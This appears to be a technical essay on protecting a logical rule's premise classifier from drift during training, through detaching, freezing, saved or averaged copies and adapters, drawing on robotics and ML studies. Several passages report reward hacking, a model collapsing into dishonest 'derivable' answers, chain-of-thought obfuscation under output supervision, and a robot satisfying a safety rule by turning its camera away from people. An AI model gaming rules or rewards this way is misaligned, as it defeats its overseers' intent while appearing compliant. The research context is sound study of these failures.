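A first attempt can refit only the bias, which takes less work and is often enough when all the scores have shifted together. In the autoencoder, restoring B's old bias raised its AUROC from 0.504 to 0.820 when the encoder had stayed fixed, but the same repair gave 0.501 after the encoder had trained at full speed.

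### An experiment that would measure the drift

A direct test needs little computing power. It could use CIFAR-100, which has 600 small photographs of each class and which He and colleagues have already used with the rule "if it is a shark, it is a fish". The network would have shared convolutional layers and two sigmoid heads, one for "shark" and one for "fish". Of the 600 shark photographs, 200 would be labelled examples, 200 would be unlabelled inputs for the rule, and 200 would be the test set.

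The experiment should use two versions of the "fish" labels to test whether mutually exclusive labels make the heads oppose each other. In one version, each photograph has only its most specific tag, so the network learns that a shark is not a fish. In the other, sharks are not labeled either way for "fish", and the network can learn "fish" from trout and rays. If the hypothesis is right, the rule should lower the "shark" output in the single-tag version and raise it in the other. Once the rule is switched on, both versions should leave out the "fish" labels for sharks so that the labels do not contradict the rule.

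From the same starting weights and with the same batches, each network would then train in four ways.

| Run | How the rule's gradient reaches the shared layers |
|---|---|
| No rule | Not at all |
| Ordinary rule | Through "shark" and "fish" |
| Premise detached | Through "fish" |
| Premise detached, and a stop at the input of the "fish" head | Not at all |

Each run would be done twice, once with the ordinary labels and once without them. Without labels, the run with both stops must leave "shark" unchanged, so any change would come from a mistake in the code, weight decay or normalisation statistics. With labels, that run may differ slightly from the run without a rule, because the rule changes the "fish" head and gradients from the "fish" labels pass through that head.

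With plain gradient descent and Adam, and 30 random seeds as in the autoencoder study, this comes to 840 short runs. (Without a rule or labels, nothing trains, so those runs are unnecessary.)

The main result would be the average difference in the "shark" logit on the 200 test sharks between the detached run and the run without a rule for the same seed. It should be measured after 25, 100, 400 and 1,600 steps, in case the drift peaks early. Recall, false alarms on other fish and the performance of a refitted head would show whether the change does harm.

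The researchers should decide in advance how small a change counts as negligible. For example, a drop of 0.1 in the logit lowers a premise's probability from 0.88 to 0.87. If the whole confidence interval for the change lies within the chosen margin, detaching is enough for this network. If the premise drifts about as far in the detached run as in the run with the ordinary rule, most of the damage comes through the shared layers and detaching helps little.

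The same runs could test the one-step formula. For plain gradient descent without labels, researchers would calculate the coupling at every step, add up the predicted changes and compare the total with the actual drift. If the two agree, a few trial steps would be a reasonable way to warn of drift in other networks. Repeating the detached runs with 4, 50 and 400 shared features would show whether the fading in the autoencoder came from its crowded hidden layer.

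## Freezing the shared layers or closing them to the consequent

Even with the premise detached, the rule's loss can change the shared layers through the consequent. Freezing these layers prevents this, but also stops every other loss from training them. A stop-gradient at the input of the consequent head restricts the rule's updates to that head, while other losses, such as the one on the "raven" labels, still train the shared layers.

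Freezing the shared layers and closing them to the consequent are easy to confuse because a single step of the rule gives the same result under both. The table shows that step for the worked example, where "raven" starts at 0.88 and "black" at 0.27.

| Set-up | Change in the "raven" logit | Change in the "black" logit | Can other losses change the shared layers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise detached, nothing else | −0.346 | +0.520 | Yes |
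| Premise detached, shared layers frozen | 0 | +0.173 | No |
| Premise detached, stop at the "black" head's input | 0 | +0.173 | Yes |
| Shared layers frozen, premise not detached | −0.077 | +0.173 | No |

With either remedy, "black" makes only a third as much progress on this step, because the other two thirds came through the shared layers. The detach is still needed when the layers are frozen. Without it, as the last row shows, the rule can still lower the premise through the premise head's own weights.

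### What freezing guarantees

Freezing both the shared layers and the premise head keeps a photograph's features and premise exactly the same throughout training, whatever the optimiser and however strong the coupling was. If the "raven" labels keep training the premise head, the premise can change, but only because of those labels.

Fixing the premise also removes some of the problems described earlier. Once a is constant, the detached update is the gradient of an actual loss, a(1 − c), so a small enough step of gradient descent always lowers that loss. The loss can fall only if "black" rises, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest constraint loss no longer favours a false premise.

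The first drawback of freezing the shared layers is slower training. If the worked example trains in very small steps, raising "black" from 0.27 to 0.88 takes about two and a half times as many steps with frozen layers as with trainable ones. However, "raven" stays at 0.88 instead of falling to 0.66. A higher learning rate for the head can offset the slowdown.

Freezing also preserves the premise classifier's mistakes. With a constant premise, the rule amounts to extra training examples for "black", each with a target of 1 and a weight of a. No label can remove the false examples during the run, so it makes sense to freeze a premise classifier only once it is good.

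The guarantee requires separate heads, because a shared softmax still ties the premise to the consequent. Suppose a rotated six gets a logit of 3 for "9" and 0 for everything else, which makes the premise 0.69. If the rule teaches the network to recognise sixes and the logit for "6" on this image also rises to 3, the premise falls to 0.42, even though the features and the weights for "9" haven't changed. Applying a sigmoid to only the logit for "9" would avoid this.

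### What a head cannot do with fixed features

A head's only input is the features, so if two photographs have identical features, any given head produces the same output for both, no matter how large it is or how long it trains.

Suppose the shared layers were trained only on "raven" labels and learned to ignore plumage colour. A black raven and a white raven then produce the same features, so the "black" head gives them the same output. If 70% of the photographs with those features show black birds, the head minimises the ordinary label loss by outputting 0.7 for all of them, and it misclassifies the other 30%.

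Features that nearly coincide cause a milder version of the problem. To output 0.88 for one photograph and 0.12 for another, a linear head needs a gap of 4 between their logits. If their features are only 0.1 apart, the head's weight vector must have length at least 40, and then a 0.01 change in the features can move the logit by 0.4. Trainable shared layers could instead move the two photographs' features further apart.

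The most drastic measurement of this cost comes from robotics. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, started from PaliGemma, a network pretrained on images and text, and added a new module, the action expert, that outputs a robot's movements. In one version they froze the pretrained network (the backbone) and trained only the new robot-specific parts. That version scored 0% on two tasks:

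- **Items in drawer.** A one-armed robot opens a kitchen drawer, puts three objects inside and closes it, in a kitchen it has never seen.
- **Shirt folding.** A two-armed robot folds a T-shirt, and the score depends on how square and how wrinkled the result is.

The drawer task gives a point for opening the drawer, so a score of zero means that the robot never opened it. Each policy had only ten trials per task, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation for a zero when other versions of the same system did well. Driess and colleagues explain that PaliGemma's training included no robot data, so its features lack what precise control requires.

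The figure is not generally zero, though. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) fine-tuned released robot models on simulated tasks, with and without a frozen backbone, and ran 400 trials per checkpoint.

| Model | Short tasks, all trained (%) | Short tasks, frozen (%) | Long tasks, all trained (%) | Long tasks, frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 97 | 74–75 | 85 | 30 |
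| π0.5 | 98 | 74–75 | 98 | 47 |

Freezing changed the success rates of three recent models from another family, GR00T N1.5 to N1.7, by between −6 and +1 points. Chand and Villa Floran attribute the difference between the families to pretraining. GR00T's developers kept the backbone largely frozen from the start, so its action head learned to work from fixed features. The backbone and action expert of the π models had trained together and adapted to each other. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because the two families also differ in data, architecture and size.

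All of these models had learned from robot data before the freeze, unlike the plain PaliGemma used by Driess and colleagues. That is probably part of why they kept some of their ability, although simulated tasks and real kitchens are hard to compare.

Freezing can also cause smaller drops in performance. In *When to Switch* (2026), a robot model with a frozen backbone succeeded in 33.0% of trials on average, compared with 38.9% when the backbone was trained too. The gap was ten points on tasks that stress the wording of the instruction. The researchers still kept the backbone frozen in their main experiments because training it took far more memory and computing power.

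Some of the shared layers can be frozen while the rest keep training, but the evidence on which ones to freeze is contradictory. *VLM4VLA* (2026) reports that freezing the image encoder lowered scores on the Simpler robot benchmark by 21 to 42 points across three models. *MAPS* (2025) reports that freezing the image encoders generally helped, and that freezing the language layers brought performance on the same benchmark close to zero. The models and training recipes differ, so the effect of partial freezing on performance has to be measured on the network in question. Partial freezing also doesn't make the premise safe, because the trainable layers can still change its features.

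How well a rule works with frozen shared layers depends on whether their features already hold what the consequent needs. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) tested this for robots by training only an action head on frozen features. Performance was far below that of a trainable backbone. But the features of some models became more usable after extra training on visual questions about robot scenes, especially questions about locating objects.

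This suggests training the raven network's shared layers on labels for both "raven" and "black", then freezing them before switching on the rule. Before committing to the freeze, one can fit a new "black" head to the frozen features using a few hundred labelled photographs. If that head can't learn to recognise black birds from true labels, it won't learn to from the rule either.

### How a frozen classifier can still change

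In PyTorch, freezing a layer usually means setting `requires_grad = False` on its parameters so that PyTorch doesn't compute gradients for them. The layer's output can still change, mainly because freezing parameters and switching a layer to evaluation mode control different things, as ESIEE's teaching page *Transfer Learning* explains.

**Batch normalisation.** This kind of layer subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by a standard deviation. In training mode it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so a photograph's premise depends on which other photographs happen to be in the batch. Meanwhile the layer keeps running estimates for later use. According to PyTorch's *BatchNorm1d* page, the default update is

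new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × value in this batch.

This formula uses no gradient, so a forward pass is enough to apply it. Suppose a feature has a running mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the premise head gives it a weight of 2. A photograph with the value 1 gets a logit of 2 and a premise of 0.88. Training on the rule then uses batches mostly of ravens, in which this feature averages 1. After ten batches the running mean is 0.65. If the variance stays the same, the photograph's normalised value is now 0.35, its logit is 0.70 and its premise is 0.67, even though every parameter is frozen.

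The Keras library calls these two estimates "non-trainable weights", but the layer still updates them during the forward pass, as its *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* guide explains. The guide adds that batch normalisation is the only built-in layer with such weights, which makes the source of the change easy to find.

In training mode, dropout sets a random share of the features to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. If it acts at a rate of 10% on the features of the photograph in the worked example, the premise is 0.90 in nine passes out of ten and 0.50 in the tenth. The stored classifier does not change, and the noise disappears in evaluation mode. During training, however, the rule uses a premise that varies from pass to pass, and the consequent head learns from noisy features.

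The effect can be large enough to spoil a comparison. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, re-examined a study of networks that detect epileptic seizures in brain recordings (EEG). That study used CBraMod, a network pretrained on EEG data, and compared training a classifier on top of the frozen network with retraining the network's last block before training the classifier. Retraining seemed to add 0.295 to the AUROC.

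In the released code, a line switched the whole model to training mode at the start of every pass through the data, so the "frozen" network ran with dropout on. Dropout caused random variation in the network's output 2.3 times as large as the variation between different stretches of recording. The classifier also read the wrong layer, one meant for reconstructing the input.

Once Johny and Sankoorikal had corrected both mistakes, the frozen network's AUROC rose from 0.654 to 0.920. They attribute 0.114 of the rise to evaluation mode and 0.152 to the choice of layer, but the two interact strongly, so the split is only rough. With both mistakes in place, retraining from the pretrained weights still appeared to help, by 0.087. Without them, the benefit was 0.0001. (A further flaw accounts for much of the original 0.295: by default, the released code retrained a network with random weights.)

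Many optimisers apply **weight decay**, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step to keep the weights small. This can change even a frozen parameter if its gradient is zero, because optimisers skip only parameters that have no gradient, according to PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad* page. A frozen parameter can have a zero gradient if a program resets gradients to zero instead of deleting them, or "freezes" a layer by multiplying its gradient by zero.

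AdamW, a common version of Adam, then multiplies the parameter by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, this factor is 0.99999 per step, so the parameter shrinks by almost 10% over 10,000 steps. If this happens to both the shared matrix and the premise head in the worked example, the logit falls from 2 to 1.64 and the premise from 0.88 to 0.84. Adam's running average of past gradients can also keep moving a parameter for a while after it is frozen mid-run. Leaving frozen parameters out of the optimiser prevents both problems.

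**Trainable layers before the heads.** People often freeze the large pretrained part of a network and add a small trainable layer before the heads to resize the pretrained features. If both heads use the output of that layer, it is shared, and the coupling formula applies to it as it did to the matrix W.

The new trainable part may also sit at the input. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) describes a robot model that still works with a frozen backbone because it feeds the backbone extra learnable vectors alongside the image and the instruction. A competing model, OpenVLA-OFT, had only fixed zeros in their place and failed with a frozen backbone. Learnable vectors are an attractive way to overcome the limits of fixed features for a consequent head. But if the features that the premise head uses also depend on these vectors, training them will change the premise. To prevent this, the program would have to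 compute the premise in a separate pass without the vectors.

| What still changes | Does it last after training? | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-normalisation estimates | Yes | Put the frozen layers in evaluation mode |
| Features under dropout | No | Put the frozen layers in evaluation mode |
| Weights under weight decay | Yes | Leave them out of the optimiser |
| A trainable layer before the premise head | Yes | Freeze it, or give the premise a path around it |

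Many training loops call `model.train()` on the whole network, which also puts the frozen layers back in training mode. The frozen layers have to be switched to evaluation mode after that call.

A more reliable method is to run the frozen layers once, in evaluation mode, store the features and premise values, and train the consequent head on the stored numbers. Johny and Sankoorikal did this for their more careful classifiers, which allowed them to try 30 combinations of settings for each. Storing fifty features for each of a million photographs takes about 200 megabytes. However, randomly cropped or mirrored versions of a photograph, which often help training, each need their own stored features.

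If the frozen layers run at every step, the comparison with a saved copy will expose most mistakes. In evaluation mode the two should agree up to rounding error. Evaluation mode also turns dropout off, so the comparison can't show whether dropout was active during training. Detecting that requires checking the layers' mode while training runs.

### Closing the layers to one loss

With a stop at the consequent head's input, the "raven" labels can go on improving the premise, which a freeze would prevent.

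In exchange, the guarantee is weaker, because the rule cannot move the premise directly but can still change how a later step affects it. In the worked example, the rule's first step moves the weights of the "black" head from (−1, 1) to (−0.83, 1). If the labels for "black" still reach the shared layers, as they do when the program runs the head twice, their gradient passes through these new weights, whose inner product with the premise head's weights is −1.65 instead of −2. The labels then affect "raven" differently than they would have without the rule. Stopping the gradient from those labels as well prevents this, but then the shared layers learn nothing about colour from them.

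The features that the consequent head uses also keep changing. A head that has learned to recognise black birds from the current features may do worse after training on "raven" labels has changed the shared layers. The rule should therefore stay on for as long as the shared layers are training.

As with freezing, the measurements come from robot models. They test whether stopping the gradient protects a backbone's general abilities, such as following instructions. None of the models contains a premise classifier or a logical rule, so the results show that the mechanism can work, but not how much it would protect a premise classifier from change.

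### A head that damages its own network

In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a second head to a robot model with a pretrained backbone of two billion parameters. The head predicts a heat map of where the gripper will next touch something, information that roboticists call an affordance. In simulation, the labels can be generated automatically because the physics engine records every contact. The researchers hoped that learning to predict these locations would also improve the robot's actions.

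| Model | Average success (%) | Success on the "Goal" tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No affordance head | 93.1 | 90.6 |
| Head whose gradient reaches the backbone | 85.5 | 62.0 |
| Head behind a stop, weakest wiring | 93.6 | 93.4 |
| Head behind a stop, best wiring | 96.2 | 96.2 |

When the head's gradient reached the backbone, the robot performed worse than it had with no head. The drop was mostly in the "Goal" tasks, where the robot has to work out from the instruction what to do in a familiar scene. It succeeded every time on tasks with a single obvious object. An and colleagues conclude that the head's gradient had weakened the backbone's ability to process language.

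"Wiring" here means how the head passes what it computes to the robot's controller. A learned link, called a bridge, adds one of the head's internal features to the controller's input features. In the best version, the link started with random weights. When it started at zero, it stayed close to zero, and disabling it after training made no difference.

The 10.7-point gap between 85.5% and 96.2% therefore comes from two changes, the stop and the better link. The versions with a stop but a nearly idle link scored 93.6% and 93.8%, about the same as the model with no head. So the stop seems to have prevented the harm, and the better link seems to have raised the score above that of the model with no head.

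The evidence for the harm has weaknesses. The 85.5% comes from an earlier configuration of the system, and each version used a single random seed. The four scores behind the 85.5%, one for each group of tasks, are all even whole numbers. That would be unlikely with 500 trials per score, the number used for the other versions, so there may have been only 50. Even then, a fall from 90.6% to 62.0% would be about four standard errors, too large for chance. The paper also mentions preliminary experiments in which success on such tasks dropped below 32%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

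The robot's own training loss was active throughout and could update every layer, yet it did not stop the second head from doing damage. Labels for a premise may likewise fail to keep it from drifting when the consequent's loss strongly changes the same layers.

An and colleagues stress that their gradient stop did not freeze the backbone. The loss on the robot's movements still trained every backbone parameter, and the stop kept only the affordance loss from changing them.

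### Knowledge insulation and its condition

Driess and colleagues, whose robot failed with a frozen backbone, got their best results by combining a stop-gradient with another source of training, a method they call knowledge insulation. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) present it as a way to address the damage that an untrained action expert can do to a pretrained backbone.

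The system learns each movement in two forms. The action expert produces it as a series of continuous numbers, which is fast and precise. The backbone learns to predict the same movement as a string of discrete symbols, as it already does with words. The loss on the symbols trains the backbone, and a stop-gradient blocks the action expert's gradient from reaching it.

The expert reads the backbone through attention. It compares its own "queries" with "keys" from the backbone, and the matches determine which of the backbone's "values" it takes in. A gradient can enter the backbone through either the keys or the values, so the program detaches both to block it.

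On the drawer task, this model did better than every alternative, including one that lacked only the stop. Without the stop, the robot had trouble following instructions. But on a table-clearing task, the version without the stop also did well, at least when the training data covered a single type of robot. The older π0 took 7.5 times as many training steps as the new model to reach a similar level. That difference can't all be credited to the stop, since π0 also lacked the training on discrete symbols.

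In both this version and the frozen one, the action expert's gradient never reaches the backbone. The frozen version scored 0%, while this one came first, mainly because its backbone was learning about movement from another loss. Driess and colleagues write that stopping the gradient is sensible "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions directly.

Choghari and colleagues later found a smaller benefit in a robot controller that uses the same arrangement. They trained two pairs of models and tested each model in 150 trials. The models in each pair differed only in knowledge insulation.

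| Pair | Success without insulation (%) | Success with insulation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With training on subtasks | 24.7 | 28.0 |
| Without training on subtasks | 17.3 | 26.0 |

Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the first gap could easily be chance and the second is only suggestive. Some tasks improved and others got worse. In the first pair, success at sorting tools rose from 12% to 28%, while success at folding a towel fell from 44% to 32%. These runs started from a released robot model, not a general-purpose backbone with an untrained module attached, which may be why there was less damage to prevent.

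For a rule, the condition depends on whether anything other than the rule trains the shared layers to represent what the consequent needs. In the raven network, labels for "black" on other birds could do this if their training signal reaches the shared layers.

The missing-sixes task is harder because the rule is the only source of information about sixes. Suppose "6" had its own head behind a stop. The labels for the other nine digits would train the shared layers to tell those nine apart, and the head would have to recognise sixes from the resulting features. This might work, since loops and strokes are useful for recognising many digits. But if some sixes ended up with the same features as fives, neither the labels nor the rule would separate them.

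## Giving the premise its own network or a saved copy

A stop-gradient at the input of the "black" head keeps the rule from changing the shared layers, but the head can then use only the features that the other losses produce. If the premise is computed with separate parameters instead, the rule can train every layer that "black" uses without changing the premise's value for a given photograph.

No parameter affects both logits, so the coupling K is zero for every pair of photographs. It stays zero under Adam, whose scale factors only multiply zeros. The result is also exact for large steps and long runs, because changing a parameter by any amount has no effect on an output that doesn't depend on it.

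The rule can still affect the premise's network indirectly if that network is still training on labels. Many programs clip gradients by shrinking them all by the same factor when their combined length exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 1, the label gradient in the premise's network has length 1, and the rule's gradient in the other network has length 3. The combined length is 3.16, so the label gradient shrinks to 0.32 and the premise's network learns more slowly. Clipping each network separately prevents this.

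### Where the premise's value can come from

The table compares five arrangements for a network with 100 million parameters. Training this network with Adam takes about 1.6 gigabytes of memory, because each parameter needs four four-byte numbers: its value, its gradient and two running averages. The memory figures exclude the intermediate results that training keeps for the backward pass. In all five arrangements, any fixed network runs in evaluation mode.

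| Source of the premise | Extra memory | Extra computation per step | What can still change the premise on a fixed photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 4 MB per million photographs | None | Nothing |
| Independent network that keeps learning | 1.6 GB | A second training pass | Its own labels |
| Saved copy | 0.4 GB | One forward pass | Nothing |
| Averaged copy | 0.4 GB | One forward pass and an update of the average | Drift in the trained network, after a delay |
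| Frozen base, with an adapter for the consequent | None (less than ordinary training) | One forward pass without the adapter | Nothing |

**Stored values** require the least computation. The program runs the premise classifier once over all the photographs and saves one number for each. These numbers become wrong if the photographs change, for instance if random cropping cuts the raven out of a picture whose stored value is still 0.88. New photographs have no stored value.

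An independent network needs its own labels, but these can be cheap. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small classifier on a frozen language model's features and used the classifier's probabilities as rewards. A larger model supplied the 3,766 labels it needed for about $2.43.

In a toy test, *DNA* (2022) trained networks on two prediction tasks and increased the noise in the first task a thousandfold. The tasks did not interfere at low noise. At high noise, performance on the second task got worse in a network with shared hidden layers, but not in a pair of independent networks. A rule with an unreliable premise similarly supplies noisy training for "black", which could harm "raven" if the two share layers.

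**A saved copy** needs no new labels. The program copies the premise classifier, including the layers below its head, before constraint training starts:

```
saved = copy.deepcopy(premise_classifier).eval()

# at every training step
with torch.no_grad():
    a = saved(photo)
```

The last two lines compute `a` without recording how, so the rule's loss needs no separate detach.

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) use a saved copy in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*. They train a language model to write practice tasks that another model can solve some of the time, ideally in one to three of eight attempts. Running the solver on every new task would take too long, so a probe predicts the outcome from the internal features of a frozen copy of the original task writer. Because the copy is frozen, the model in training cannot raise its reward by shifting those features. In tests with one of the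 actual solvers, the share of coding tasks in the target range rose from 10.1% to 20.0%.

**An adapter used only by the consequent** gives "black" its own features without a second full network. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weights. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank-8 adapter has 16,000 parameters, compared with a million in the layer itself. The program freezes the base network and runs it twice, once without the adapter for the premise and once with it for the consequent.

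In the worked example, the rule's change to the shared matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so even a rank-1 adapter could hold it. The "black" logit could then rise by the full 0.520 while the "raven" logit stays the same. With frozen layers and no adapter, the "black" logit rises by only 0.173.

Wolf and colleagues come close to this arrangement in their maths and coding set-ups, where they train the task writer through adapters while the probe reads the original model. The adapters have to stay separate after training too. Engineers often merge an adapter into the base weights to save computation, but doing so here would pass the altered features to the premise head.

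### A copy that follows slowly

An averaged copy is a compromise between a saved copy and the current network. After every step, the program updates each of its weights:

new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × current weight.

The number 0.999 is the decay. *LoopRPT* (2026), which uses such a copy to train language models, writes out what the average contains. After n steps, the original weights make up 0.999ⁿ of the average, and later versions of the network make up the rest, with recent ones weighted most heavily. If the weights move at a steady rate, the average trails them by 0.999/0.001 = 999 steps.

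Suppose the rule lowers the trained network's "raven" logit by 0.001 per step, starting from 2, and the logit responds linearly to the weights.

| Steps | Share of original weights in the average (%) | Raven, trained network | Raven, averaged copy | Raven, saved copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 2,000 | 14 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 3,000 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
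| 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The averaged copy stops recognising the raven about 950 steps after the trained network does. Averaging only delays the effect of steady drift, but it works well against a brief disturbance. If the logit dropped by 1 for a hundred steps and then recovered, the averaged copy's logit would fall by only about 0.1.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) measures the delay in image classifiers that adapt to corrupted photographs without labels. A student network learns to match a teacher network's predictions on altered versions of the same photographs. The teacher's weights are usually a running average of the student's, with a decay of 0.999. The paper compares this kind of teacher with one whose weights never change. The table gives the student's accuracy on ImageNet-C, a standard set of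 corrupted photographs, and on CCC, a much longer sequence of changing corruptions.

| Teacher | ImageNet-C, once (%) | ImageNet-C, 20 times (%) | CCC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no adaptation) | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Averaged copy | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Fixed weights | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |

The averaged teacher looked fine after a single pass, but after 20 passes the student's average accuracy was worse than with no adaptation. In one of the methods tested, a slower average, with a decay of 0.9999, did better than fixed weights over 20 passes but fell well below them by 100. An averaged copy can therefore look safe in a short trial and still degrade later.

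The student learns the teacher's mistakes directly, and the teacher then absorbs them back from the student. In a rule, the premise only controls how strongly the rule pushes another output, so the same feedback may be much weaker.

The fixed teacher also isn't quite the fixed classifier a rule needs, because its batch normalisation uses the statistics of the current batch. In a separate comparison on the repeated ImageNet-C, using current-batch statistics alone raised the accuracy of a pretrained network with fixed weights from 18.0% to 31.4%.

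Another option is to replace the copy from time to time. Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, trained a language model on chemistry questions, with an earlier version of the model as its teacher. After 100 steps, refreshing the teacher every 50 steps gave the best result of any fixed schedule. But in 300-step runs, a refresh at step 150 copied the model in an unstable state, and accuracy later fell from 0.744 to zero within two steps. The model collapsed under this schedule in all three chemistry runs.

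An averaged teacher with a lag of about 24 steps ended at 0.713, and a teacher fixed at the start ended at 0.725. The best result, 0.806, came from refreshing the teacher only when the reward improved and answer lengths looked normal. The equivalent for a premise classifier would be to replace the saved copy only with a version that does at least as well on recall and false alarms.

Lagging copies come from reinforcement learning, where they make the targets of temporal-difference learning change more slowly. According to *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026), early deep Q-learning copied the network at intervals, and methods with a separate action-choosing network used averaged weights. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) mixed 0.5% of the current weights into the copy at each step, which gives a lag of about 200 steps. *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017) applied averaging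 to learning from partly labelled data and used the averaged network to supply targets for the student network.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses an averaged copy of a language model to limit how much the model changes during reinforcement learning. The averaged copy and a second change to the training loss together raised the score on a set of olympiad maths problems from 50.8% to 53.9%.

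In all these methods, the copy is meant to follow the network because later versions should provide better targets. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* proves that, for linear estimates and under certain conditions, copying rarely enough or averaging slowly enough leads to the correct solution. There is less reason for a copy of a premise classifier to follow the original. If training on its labels is still improving the classifier, an averaged copy picks up both the improvement and the drift.

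### The trained network's own premise

A saved copy protects the value that the rule uses. The trained network may have its own "raven" head on the shared layers, and the rule's updates to "black" still change those layers. After the first step of the worked example, the saved copy gives 0.881 for "raven", while the trained network gives 0.839, the same value it would give with the detach alone.

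Over a long training run, a saved copy can make this drift worse. In the example where "raven" fell three units for every unit that "black" rose, the falling premise weakened the rule's push, and training stalled with "black" at 0.27 and "raven" at about 0.02. With a saved copy, the push keeps its strength, so "black" can reach 0.88. If the couplings stayed constant, the trained network would then give "raven" a probability of about three in a million.

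None of this matters if the finished system only outputs "black". If it also outputs "raven", it can get that label from the saved copy, which requires running two networks. If it uses the trained network's "raven" output instead, someone has to check that this output still works.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Gemma-3-12B to correct or retract its own factual errors, using probes to reward good corrections. During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original model. Afterwards, the researchers used the probes to pick the best of 32 candidate corrections, reading features from either the original or the trained model. The success rates were almost the same, so they could drop the original and avoid doubling the number of parameters. However, this comparison used one training run, and picking the best candidate depends only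 on the order of the scores.

A fixed cutoff is more fragile, as Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained a small language model to say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They also rewarded the model for answering "derivable" without a proof, and in some runs it ended up giving that answer almost every time. Before training, a linear probe they fitted to the model's features could tell statements that follow from those that don't with 99% accuracy.

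They then applied this probe, unchanged, to ten models that had collapsed in this way. It still ranked the statements well (AUROC 0.92–0.99), but at its original cutoff it classified 55–98% of the underivable statements as derivable. In runs where the model ended up answering honestly, the same probe and cutoff were 91–99.6% accurate.

The reward in these runs acted on the same answer the probe was meant to predict, so the shift was probably larger than it would be with a rule about a different output.

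How far the features move also depends on the kind of training. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that they hardly moved in models trained only by reinforcement learning, where their cosines with the base models' features were at least 0.9998. For models trained on another model's outputs, the cosines were between 0.79 and 0.96. Bottman and Oblomkov also used reinforcement learning, so the method alone doesn't guarantee that the features stay in place.

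### What separation costs

Separation takes more memory and computation, and it prevents the premise from learning from the other output. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) describes this trade-off for programs that both choose actions and estimate future rewards. Separate networks avoid interference between the two objectives, but a shared network lets each use features learned for the other. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the choice as a trade-off.

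In the raven example, a premise classifier with its own network can't learn from a large set of labels for "black", which might have helped it learn about plumage and lighting. This matters most if "raven" has few labels. A saved copy keeps what it learned from joint training before it was saved, but it learns nothing afterwards.

Interference can also occur between parts of a single model's output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) reports that training on a language model's final output can also change the reasoning before it, and that two countermeasures helped.

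A saved copy also keeps its mistakes. If it classifies glossy crows as ravens, the rule will treat them as ravens for the whole run, even if new labels have since corrected the trained network. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a similar set-up, in which a program kept learning from a reward model that the researchers had frozen after an initial phase. Freezing the model was enough when it had already captured the true reward, but otherwise the program learned to exploit the model's errors and its performance collapsed.

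Even an accurate saved copy can become less accurate as its inputs change. Tsatsos set the threshold of each probe so that it caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection. With no change to any weights, the same probes on the same models caught only 19–34% of the harmful prompts in a second collection. A raven classifier fitted to summer photographs could fail in the same way on photographs taken in snow.

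Sójka and colleagues found that keeping a teacher fixed while the inputs change can reduce accuracy. With CoTTA, an established adaptation method, accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C was 52.8% with the usual averaged teacher and 35.4% with a fixed one, which was still better than no adaptation. They suggest letting the teacher adapt for a limited number of steps before fixing it.

### When the model influences its inputs

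Zero coupling protects the premise on a fixed input. But a model that acts in the world can influence which inputs it gets, so it can satisfy the rule by making the premise actually false.

Suppose a warehouse robot is trained with a constraint loss for the rule "if a person is in view, move slowly", and a separate, frozen detector supplies the premise. With a person in view, the detector outputs 0.9 and the robot's score for moving slowly is 0.2, so the penalty is 0.72. If the robot turns its camera to the wall, the detector correctly outputs 0.1 because nobody is in view, and the penalty falls to 0.08, though the robot moves as fast as before.

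Detaching the premise doesn't help here, because ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't differentiate the penalty. It makes actions more likely if they were followed by a better reward, and turning the camera is one of those actions.

The task writer in Wolf and colleagues has this kind of influence because it writes the text that the frozen probe reads. When trained against a single fixed probe, it produced more tasks of the right difficulty, but its tasks also converged on one topic. Giving each task the lowest score from several probes reduced this convergence and kept most of the gain.

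Engineers who generate controllers automatically from logical specifications have long known this problem. These specifications often have the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system must meet these guarantees". According to *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019), the tools regularly produce controllers that meet such a specification by making an assumption fail. In one example from *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), a system that should grant requests can make an assumption fail, and so meet its specification, by never granting any.

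*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) points out that this outcome may be intended in some applications. A robot's designers may want it to keep away from people, but they don't want it to look away from them.

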